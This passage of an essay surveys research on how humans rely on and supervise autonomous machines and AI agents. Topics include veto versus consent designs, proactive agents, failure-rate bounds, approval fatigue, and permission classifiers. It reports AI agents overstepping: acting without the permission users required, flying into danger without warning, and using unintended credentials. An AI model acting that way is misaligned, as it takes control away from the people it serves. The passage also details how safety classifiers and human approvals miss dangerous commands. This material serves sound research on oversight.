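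Requiring a person's consent is another way to keep them involved. In the drone experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, 41 people each did four surveillance missions, with a different division of work each time. The software found targets and, except in the manual condition, also helped label them as friendly, neutral or enemy. In each mission it missed 2 of the 26 targets, and when it labelled the other 24, it got 2 wrong. At the end of each mission, participants had to choose a convoy route with no enemies on it.

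| Condition | Who labelled a target | Wrong routes chosen (of 41) | Rated effectiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help | 4 | 3.7 |
| Advice | The person, after seeing a suggestion | 0 | 3.3 |
| Consent | The software, but the person had to confirm | 1 | 4.1 |
| Veto | The software, unless the person changed it | 2 | 3.7 |

People identified more targets correctly under consent and veto than in the other two conditions, with less stress and a lighter workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures. But participants left more of the software's labelling mistakes uncorrected under veto, where they no longer had to open each target. There were too few wrong routes to rank the conditions by them. Advice was a poor choice because people still did all the labelling and also had to read a suggestion.

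Dividing the work by role may be more effective than having a person assign every task. In a simulated defence of a military base, 24 people each worked with a partner to manage several unmanned vehicles. In half the trials the person directed the partner, and in the other half each of the two carried out their own role. Teams divided by role did better on every performance measure, and the operators had less work. Some people had a human partner and others a software one, which made no difference to performance, although people trusted the human partners more. A returning crew could give the software whole jobs, such as controlling cabin temperature, instead of single commands. But the roles in the experiment were fixed in advance, and people who arrive partway through have to agree on them while the work is going on.

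Some actions are too urgent for the machine to wait for a human's approval. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people act as analysts aboard a simulated surveillance aircraft flown by a program. One version of the program followed a set route, and the analyst had to steer it away from armed ships. The other version avoided the ships on its own, which greatly reduced the damage when there were many ships but made missions longer.

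Having the program avoid ships itself may also have left people knowing less about the situation. In the busy missions, 44 percent passed a question about it when the program avoided ships itself, compared with 70 percent when it didn't. Part of that gap may come from the questions, which also differed. One asked how many red targets had appeared, and another asked which quarter of the area was emptiest.

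Occasionally, when the program could find no safe path, it flew on into range of the ships' weapons without warning, and some analysts failed to take over. Its designers had programmed it to steer on its own initiative but not to report when it could no longer do so safely. A machine that has to give up some freedom to act when people arrive should still be fully free to warn them.

### Robots with and without an operator

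*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a person adds to robots that can already do the job. It covers 16 missions modelled on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's contest in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, helmets and dummies of survivors. Four of the missions were earlier cave runs, all with an operator. The other twelve directly compared robots with an operator to fully autonomous robots on an outdoor course in Brisbane, where three or four robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects.

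In six of these runs an operator could direct the robots. In the other six the robots chose where to go, and the operator only checked the objects they reported. Safety staff followed the robots in every run.

| | With an operator | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found (of 96) | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered (square metres) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |
| Average time from a robot's detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

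The operator helped mostly in particular places. In one pair of runs, the robots with an operator found 14 objects and those without found 7, because an obstacle had left a narrow gap that the robots couldn't get through alone. In three of the six pairs, both teams found the same number of objects within the time limit. The results for individual runs suggest that the total of 81 includes two objects found after time ran out, so the real difference between the teams may be slightly larger.

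Operators rarely drove the robots. The robots spent 70 percent of the time under what the team calls directed autonomy, in which the operator assigns a task or marks an area as important and the robots work out the rest. When they directed the robots, operators reported more mental effort and took longer to look at what the robots had found.

Watching the robots work alone made the operators less inclined to interfere. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators lost confidence in the robots, took manual control, and rolled them over, damaging the hardware. But there were only two operators, and each had experience from about 100 runs, which people arriving at an unfamiliar machine don't have.

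In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people with different levels of expertise. Each person watched the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation from the intervention to see how much ground the robot covered.

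The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others, and the robot did not cover significantly more ground with their help than alone. It did cover more with help from the 11 people of intermediate experience and the 5 experienced ones, who gave it more time to resolve problems on its own. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators 6.8, so a newcomer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the machine should defer to them on a technical matter.

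Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to notice that it was stuck. All but two said they would help if it asked. This suggests that in the first hours after people arrive, the machine should carry on with the work it can do and say when it can't. An older study, *I call shotgun!*, also supports this. More than 100 novices searched with a real robot, and they did best when the robot drove and they gave it only occasional directions.

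In Surface Avatar, a series of tests by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and ESA, astronauts on the International Space Station chose how closely to direct robots in a mock Martian landscape near Munich. They worked with up to four robots, including a wheeled humanoid, a rover and a four-legged walker. An astronaut could guide a robot's arm directly and feel the forces on it through a hand controller, or pick a task such as collecting a sample and leave the movements to the robot.

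The tests show that one person can move between close and loose control during a job, if the designers have built both. They are weak evidence about when to use each. Only a handful of astronauts took part, and someone who takes manual control of an arm may do so because the robot is performing poorly, the task is delicate, or they enjoy it.

### AI agents that work unasked

Developers of AI agents have started to study initiative as a measurable ability. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Proactivity-Gym, with ten scenarios that each cover seven to ten simulated days. The agent handles requests from a simulated user and can also spot things the user needs but hasn't asked for. Sometimes the right choice is to do nothing, because the need has passed. Simulated users differ in whether they want the agent to only *prepare* material, *suggest*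 a step for review, or *execute* it without further confirmation.

Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5 did best at finding useful work and doing it correctly, scoring 65.1 out of 100. It was much weaker at holding back: it put urgent work first and deferred the rest in 51.7 percent of cases, and went exactly as far as the user wanted in 52.4 percent. Every other model scored below 20 percent on deferring work. These tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off. Turning reasoning up for GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9, but did not keep improving its judgement of how far to go.

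Thirty people also read scenarios of this kind and said what they would accept. Only 26.7 percent of their answers favoured correct help that competed with work already under way. But 97.8 percent favoured help given in the user's off hours, even though the result needed correcting the next morning. This gives an agent whose user has just returned a reason to stop side projects that use the same computers or attention as the user's work, and to save them for the next absence.

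Participants also lost trust in an agent that did the right thing without permission. In one scenario, a user tells an agent always to ask before adding study sessions to a calendar. It asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session to a free slot, with every detail correct, and only reports it afterwards. Across scenarios like this, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent began to overstep, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent that had been overstepping went back to asking. The participants were reading logs about somebody else, and might judge their own agent more kindly if it saved them time.

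AI models graded the agents more leniently than people did. They gave Claude Opus 5 between 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5 for being understandable and competent, even though it misjudged how much initiative to take almost half the time. A developer who relied on such grades could unknowingly train an agent to overstep.

Kaur and colleagues draw their account of overstepping from research on employees. Every role has a core of fixed duties, where departing from procedure endangers others. Initiative is welcome in the zone around this core because people can correct mistakes there. Anything beyond that zone is overreach, which causes conflict even when the intentions are good. The boundaries depend on the role and on how easily others can repair the damage. A machine's role shrinks when people return, so an action that was acceptable while it worked alone can become overreach. For example, a machine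 may reasonably choose a scoring threshold at midnight, but it would be overreaching if it changed the threshold at ten in the morning, when the researcher is at the next desk.

### After a refusal

People will sometimes refuse an agent's offer of help. When a user said "not now" or "go away", LookOut nodded and vanished. An agent with a long-running job has more reason to offer again, and Horvitz's rule doesn't always prevent it from going ahead despite the refusal.

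Suppose an agent is 70 percent sure that a user would benefit from having some old files reorganised, and proposes it. The user turns down 90 percent of unhelpful proposals, but also 20 percent of helpful ones through being busy. After a refusal, the probability that the work would help falls to

0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.34

After the refusal, the agent's confidence is well below a threshold of 60 percent, so it should drop the idea. But if it had started out 95 percent sure, the same refusal would have left it 81 percent sure, and under the rule it should reorganise the files anyway.

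The agent therefore can't rely on the calculation alone to decide when to hold back, just as it can't when deciding whether to obey a stop order. The user had the right to refuse, so the agent has to defer however sure it is. It can raise the matter again if something relevant changes, for instance if the disk will now be full by Friday. Repeating the proposal every hour with no new facts would wear the user down.

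When a user rejects a proposal, the agent should also avoid close substitutes for it. An agent that may not reorganise the files shouldn't set up a scheduled job that does the same thing overnight. But the agent still has its other duties, and it should keep making backups even if the user was curt about the files.

### Four grades of initiative

These findings fit a scheme with four grades of initiative, and a machine can have a different grade for each job. People were present throughout most of the experiments behind the scheme, so applying it when humans arrive takes judgement.

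| Grade | What the machine does | When it fits | Example on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and report | Does the job and tells people | The job is routine, easy to undo and in nobody's way | Balancing the batteries |
| Propose | Prepares one particular action and waits for approval | The machine has a good plan, but a mistake would harm or hinder people | Cutting the power to a module |
| Ask | Puts an open question before making a plan | The right choice depends on what people intend | Which module the crew will sleep in |
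| Wait | Starts nothing and doesn't raise the matter again | Somebody has refused, or has taken over the job | The power cut, once the crew has said no |

When people arrive, the machine should stay at "act and report" for jobs they would otherwise have to order needlessly. It should drop to "propose" for anything else that could affect them, even if it did the job alone for months, because mistakes are now more serious and it can more easily ask first. Proposals also suit newcomers, who can judge a specific plan more easily than they can think of one. If several proposals are waiting, the machine should present them together at a convenient moment, with the urgent ones first.

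A job can move to a freer grade when the machine has learned the people's plans and they have approved the same kind of action several times without changing it. Approvals count for little if the person was too tired to read the requests. Only somebody with authority over the job should be able to grant more freedom, and they should specify the kind of action it covers. For example, ten approved power cuts in storage modules don't justify letting the machine cut power in the laboratory.

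Moving to a stricter grade should be easier. A person can order it at any time, and the machine should do it unprompted when:

- a result surprises it;
- the people change their plans;
- someone new takes charge;
- a person undoes something it did.

It should then say so, because people may otherwise assume that the job is still getting done.

Designers should list exceptions for emergencies beforehand, as they should for a handover. If a fault will do serious harm before anyone can answer, the machine should take the mildest step that makes the situation safe and report it at once. No grade should stop the machine from giving a warning. Under "wait", it should hold back actions and proposals but still report that the cabin is filling with smoke.

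When the crew leaves, most jobs can return to the grades they had in the empty ship, since the software can no longer get a quick answer and a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone. The crew's refusals should stay in force until somebody with authority lifts them. Otherwise the software could cut power to a module as soon as the hatch closed and ruin an experiment the crew had left running there.

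## How far to rely on a machine after it has worked alone

How much a machine may do without being asked should depend partly on how often it makes mistakes. People who return after weeks away have little to judge by except its record from when it worked alone. How much a record without failures proves depends on who was checking and whether the next job resembles the earlier ones.

### Trust and reliance

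Much of the research on this problem starts from *Trust in Automation* (2004), by Lee and See. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving a job to the machine or skipping a check. Trust and reliance can each exist without the other. For example, an astronaut who distrusts the software may still let it run the ship overnight because the whole crew has to sleep.

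*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) summarises Lee and See's account, in which people base their trust on a system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A returning crew may know the system's performance only from logs and may not understand its process. The system was built to look after an empty ship, so its purpose no longer quite matches what the crew needs.

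Lee and See say trust should match what a system can do and be specific to a function and a time. A crew might reasonably trust the software to balance the batteries but not to close hatches, and trust it less on their first day aboard than ground controllers did the week before.

High trust does not mean that a team is performing well. In Kalluri's simulations of human-robot teams under several sets of conditions, the unreliable robot ended up with the highest trust, although its team succeeded at only 33 percent of its tasks. The simulated people were rules in a program, so the result illustrates that high trust can accompany poor performance but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

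### What a clean record can show

Suppose an agent has done 200 tasks alone with no known failures. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of 200 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 1.5 percent, so 1.5 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

This assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If only half of them would have come to light, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*/2)²⁰⁰, and the bound doubles to about 3 percent. A rough formula covers both cases:

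upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (number of independent tasks × share of failures noticed)

| Tasks with no known failure | Share of failures noticed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | All | 1.5% |
| 200 | Half | 3% |
| 200 | One in ten | 15% |
| 20 | All | 14% |
| None of this kind | – | No useful bound |

After a machine has worked alone, it is hard to estimate what share of its failures have been noticed. People arriving in the morning will see that a program has crashed, but they may not notice a sample size of 20 that should have been 2,000. If the machine also wrote the record of its work, the share of failures noticed depends on its ability to recognise its own mistakes. Evidence the machine didn't produce is more reliable, such as readings from a sensor the software doesn't control or a supplier's own account of what it was paid.

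The tasks may not be independent either. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoice format will misread every invoice from that supplier. If the 200 tasks fall into 20 groups that each succeed or fail together, the record contains only 20 separate trials and the bound is 14 percent.

The last row of the table matters most when people arrive, because working with people is a different task. If a robot has crossed an empty module 200 times without hitting anything, neither the 1.5 percent bound nor the 3 percent bound applies to crossing a module with an astronaut floating in it.

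A single failure rate also hides differences that matter to someone deciding how far to rely on an agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded request or a tool that times out;
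- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, or how often it breaks limits and how much harm that does.

They score consistency of outcome as (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on repeated attempts at one task. An agent that always succeeds at the same half of its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, though both succeed half the time. A returning user could learn which jobs to give the first agent, but would have to check everything the second one did.

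Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. They leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent would still have an excellent average.

### An assistant that helped in the laboratory

Daphne-AT, a Texas A&M University software assistant for astronauts, had a good record that didn't carry over to a new setting. It monitors a habitat's life support, alerts the crew when a reading such as the oxygen level leaves its normal range, suggests causes and supplies repair procedures. According to *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022), it draws on a network of several hundred linked components, faults and procedures.

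Twelve people took part in the first test, in a laboratory simulation of HERA, NASA's habitat in Houston. They worked on five faults with Daphne and five without. Texas A&M Engineering reports that people resolved more faults in less time with Daphne and had a lower mental workload, while their situation awareness did not change significantly. Josan (2022) concluded in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* that Daphne would be a valuable tool for crews working without support from the ground, especially when time was short.

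The researchers then took Daphne into the real HERA for four missions of 45 days, with 16 people whose backgrounds resembled those of astronauts. In the first mission, each crew member handled six faults alone, three of them with Daphne. The crew then handled six harder ones together, again using Daphne for half. In HERA, Daphne made no significant difference to how quickly people resolved faults. (The university's article counts eight crews, not four.)

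Trust did not clearly change. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports average scores on a standard questionnaire of 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 when HERA crew members worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a group. The 4.7-point difference between the laboratory and the solo HERA sessions has a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be chance.

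Selva, who led the project, attributes part of the difference in performance to training and experience. The laboratory participants were graduate students. The HERA crews were engineers, pilots and other professionals who had more time with Daphne and more practice at resolving faults, and people who already know what to do have less to gain from an assistant.

The assistant had also changed. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, by Dutta, Josan and colleagues, reports that its speech recognition became much worse in the habitat, probably because of echoes. Early testing showed that it lacked a wake word, which crew members needed to talk to it while their hands were busy with equipment. The team dropped the spoken interface for the campaign. This version of Daphne also could not use what the crew told it, so an astronaut who saw a clogged filter could not add that to the diagnosis.

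The people, their training, the building and the interface all changed between the two tests, so nobody can say how much each contributed. With only 16 people in the four missions, a modest benefit could also have gone undetected. Daphne never ran a habitat by itself, so comparing these tests to a crew's arrival is an analogy. Still, if an assistant can lose its measured advantage when it moves from a simulated habitat to the real one, a caretaker program's reliability could also change when a crew boards its empty ship.

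### What crews want, and what explanations do

People who might fly with such software are wary of it. For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) sent a survey to a specialised group of 123 people and received 25 replies, mostly from people with experience as astronauts or in analog missions. None wanted AI to make decisions fully autonomously. They preferred an assistant under human supervision, considered it essential that an override always be available, and reported moderate trust. They accepted more risk in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation.

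The survey records preferences, and only a fifth of the group answered, perhaps those with the firmest views. Respondents also wanted near-perfect reliability when the stakes were high, which a record of solo work can rarely show. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is at most one in 1,000 takes almost 3,000 independent tasks with no failures, and someone must be able to notice every failure.

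All the respondents wanted to take part in developing and training the systems they would use. That would give a crew some knowledge of a system's process and purpose before arrival, so they would not have to judge it by performance alone.

Explanations could supply some of the same knowledge later. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, had people diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with Daphne in two sessions. Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in the other. Participants did much worse when the evidence left the diagnosis uncertain, and the detailed explanations improved performance especially in those cases.

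That suggests giving long explanations only in doubtful cases, which also takes less of the reader's time. But this only works if the machine can detect which cases are doubtful. If a ship's software misjudged a sensor with high confidence, it would give the crew a short explanation when they needed a detailed one.

An explanation can also change how people feel about a system without helping them use it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared types of explanation in a simulator by measuring performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference separately. A designer who measured only trust could choose the most persuasive explanation instead of the most useful one.

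### Approval fatigue

The best data on how people rely on AI agents come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or somebody interrupts it.

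Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 percent of cases, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, which is consistent with that interpretation. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may give it harder work. The method also requires someone to watch. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, so these figures mostly describe people at their desks and apply only loosely to someone who comes back after a night away.

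Newer data make the step-by-step method look worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because the approved requests may have been harmless. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers refused it.

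Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people who have to approve action after action stop paying close attention to them.

Users seem to read more carefully when there is more to decide. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people still read what the agent writes.

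Anthropic used these results to justify auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it would have let through, so adding habitual human approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

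The company was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

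Fatigue also leads people to grant standing permissions. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some time turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A colleague who takes over the next morning may inherit such a permission without knowing it.

### Errors that nobody flags

Reviewing finished work is closer to what a returning person does. For *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it properly. Some had done so deliberately, because the task didn't matter much or the AI had been right so often. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked properly. One interviewee said an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

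The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, and an agent wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code was correct. In another third, it contained an error that made a visible check fail. In the rest, it contained a silent error, meaning the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

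Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the failures for which they gave a rating. They were almost as confident when they had missed the error as when they had fixed it.

The time people spent on a task was a better guide to whether they resolved the silent error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing an error takes time, so this doesn't prove that slower reading would have caught more errors. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents didn't, so someone who has supervised agents for a year may be no better at spotting this kind of mistake than someone new to them.

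A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. When a silent error came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a person who finds a mistake in the morning's results may go back to skimming after the next correct result.

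People also tend to become more comfortable relying on a machine as they spend time with it. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, mentions a study in which this happened with an autonomous drone. This is reasonable if people have seen the machine handle difficult cases, since they learn little about the cases that worry them by watching it repeat an easy task.

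### When checking is worth the time

Checking also takes time, so more of it is not always better. Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and catches 40 percent of failures, roughly what the programmers managed, and a missed failure takes 10 hours to repair. Both times are invented. If the failure rate is *p*, a review saves an average of 0.4 × 600 × *p* minutes of repairs, so it saves more time than it takes when *p* is above 4.2 percent.

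For familiar work with a well-supported upper bound of 1.5 percent on the failure rate, reviewing each task would take 10 minutes and save less than four on average. A manager who insisted on it would be relying on the agent too little. But if a failure would lose 100 hours, review is worthwhile at any failure rate above 0.42 percent, and 200 clean tasks can't show that the rate is below that. The same record can therefore justify skipping the review of a draft report but be far too weak to justify skipping it for a payment run.

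Whether a review is worth doing also depends on how many failures it catches. One that catches 80 percent of failures in the same 10 minutes is worth doing even if the failure rate is half as high. A review helps only if it comes before the damage, so it can't help with an email the agent sent overnight.

### Building up reliance, and rebuilding it

It is sensible to start by keeping a separate record for each kind of task and noting who checked each result. Tasks done jointly with people should be counted separately from those the AI did alone. Ten joint tasks without a failure, all properly checked, still leave an upper bound of 26 percent on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 5 percent takes 59 such tasks, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299. The count should also restart when the developer changes the model or the harness, because the old record describes a different system.

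These numbers are too large for a crew or an office to wait for, so permissions have to grow in stages, like the grades of initiative. Early stages should cover actions that people can easily undo, because mistakes there do little harm, even if they are frequent, and still add to the record. An approval shouldn't count as a thorough check. If people catch one failure in seven, as the paid testers did with dangerous commands, 200 approvals provide about as much evidence as 27 or 28 thorough checks.

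Spot checks use people's time better than skimming many tasks. Someone who thoroughly examines 20 tasks learns as much about the failure rate as someone who glances at 200 and catches only one in ten of the failures. The person should choose the tasks at random, because an agent or a tired colleague would tend to choose the ones that look interesting. They should also read the original evidence before the agent's handover report. Checking on a fixed schedule is better than checking when something feels wrong, because the programmers' attention seemed to fade quickly. Random checks can miss rare disasters, though, so people should review every irreversible action of a new kind before the agent takes it.

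Eventually a check will find a failure. One known failure in 200 tasks raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.5 to 2.35 percent, which is a small change if the failure was an ordinary mistake. People often react more strongly. Kalluri cites a large meta-analysis in which failures reduced trust about one and a half times as much as successes increased it. Sometimes the stronger reaction is right, because a single failure can reveal a class of others. For example, an agent that has used one credential it was never meant to have may be able to reach ten more.

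Researchers have tried to repair trust with apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Kalluri reports that Esterwood and Robert found none of these fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. In the study *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, explanations increased trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in one that had lied.

After a machine fails, a returning crew needs to know what caused the failure and whether anyone has fixed it. They don't need an apology, and one that restores their trust without lowering the failure rate leaves them worse off. After any fix, somebody should rerun the failed task and others like it. Until those succeed, the machine should not do that kind of task unsupervised, but it should keep its freedom on unrelated work that it does well. If the crew took away all its freedom after one mistake, they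 would soon have to do jobs like balancing the batteries by hand.

### An argument against calibration as the goal

Everything so far assumes that people should match their reliance to a machine's reliability. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have applied this idea too broadly. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool recommends one, correctly identifying it as the shorter. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but the choice also depended on safety.

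They argue that calibration works in "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known and somebody can say which answer was correct. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all the options or even what they want, and the AI's advice can alter their goals as they go, so there is no fixed standard for measuring the AI's reliability. Deciding whether to follow its advice is also only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

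Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people with the earlier questions of what they are trying to achieve, which options exist and how to choose between them. In the overnight research run, for example, the agent's past successes can't establish whether it was right to cut six families of models to two, because that depends on what the researcher hoped to learn. After reading 166 reports based on two families, the researcher may also find it harder to remember why the other four seemed important.

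One reply is that researchers only need a more precise theory of reliance, based on known costs and probabilities like the invented ones above. Benk and Sokol answer that such a theory works only after someone has decided what the problem is. They concede that their own approach is hard to apply, because people judge decisions by results and few would call the hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning.

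Benk and Sokol argue their case without an experiment, and their paper offers little help to a crew facing a pressure alarm. A crew member with ten minutes to act still has to decide whether to trust the software, and its failure rate on similar alarms is the best evidence available. Benk and Sokol accept that trust matters and that calibration suits well-defined problems. Their objection applies most strongly to choices a machine made alone that can't be checked against a correct answer. A person returning to such choices should ask what the alternatives were before asking how often the machine is right. For example, a manager can rely on an agent to compare 4,000 invoices with a price list and still reject its decision to ignore every difference below 2 percent.
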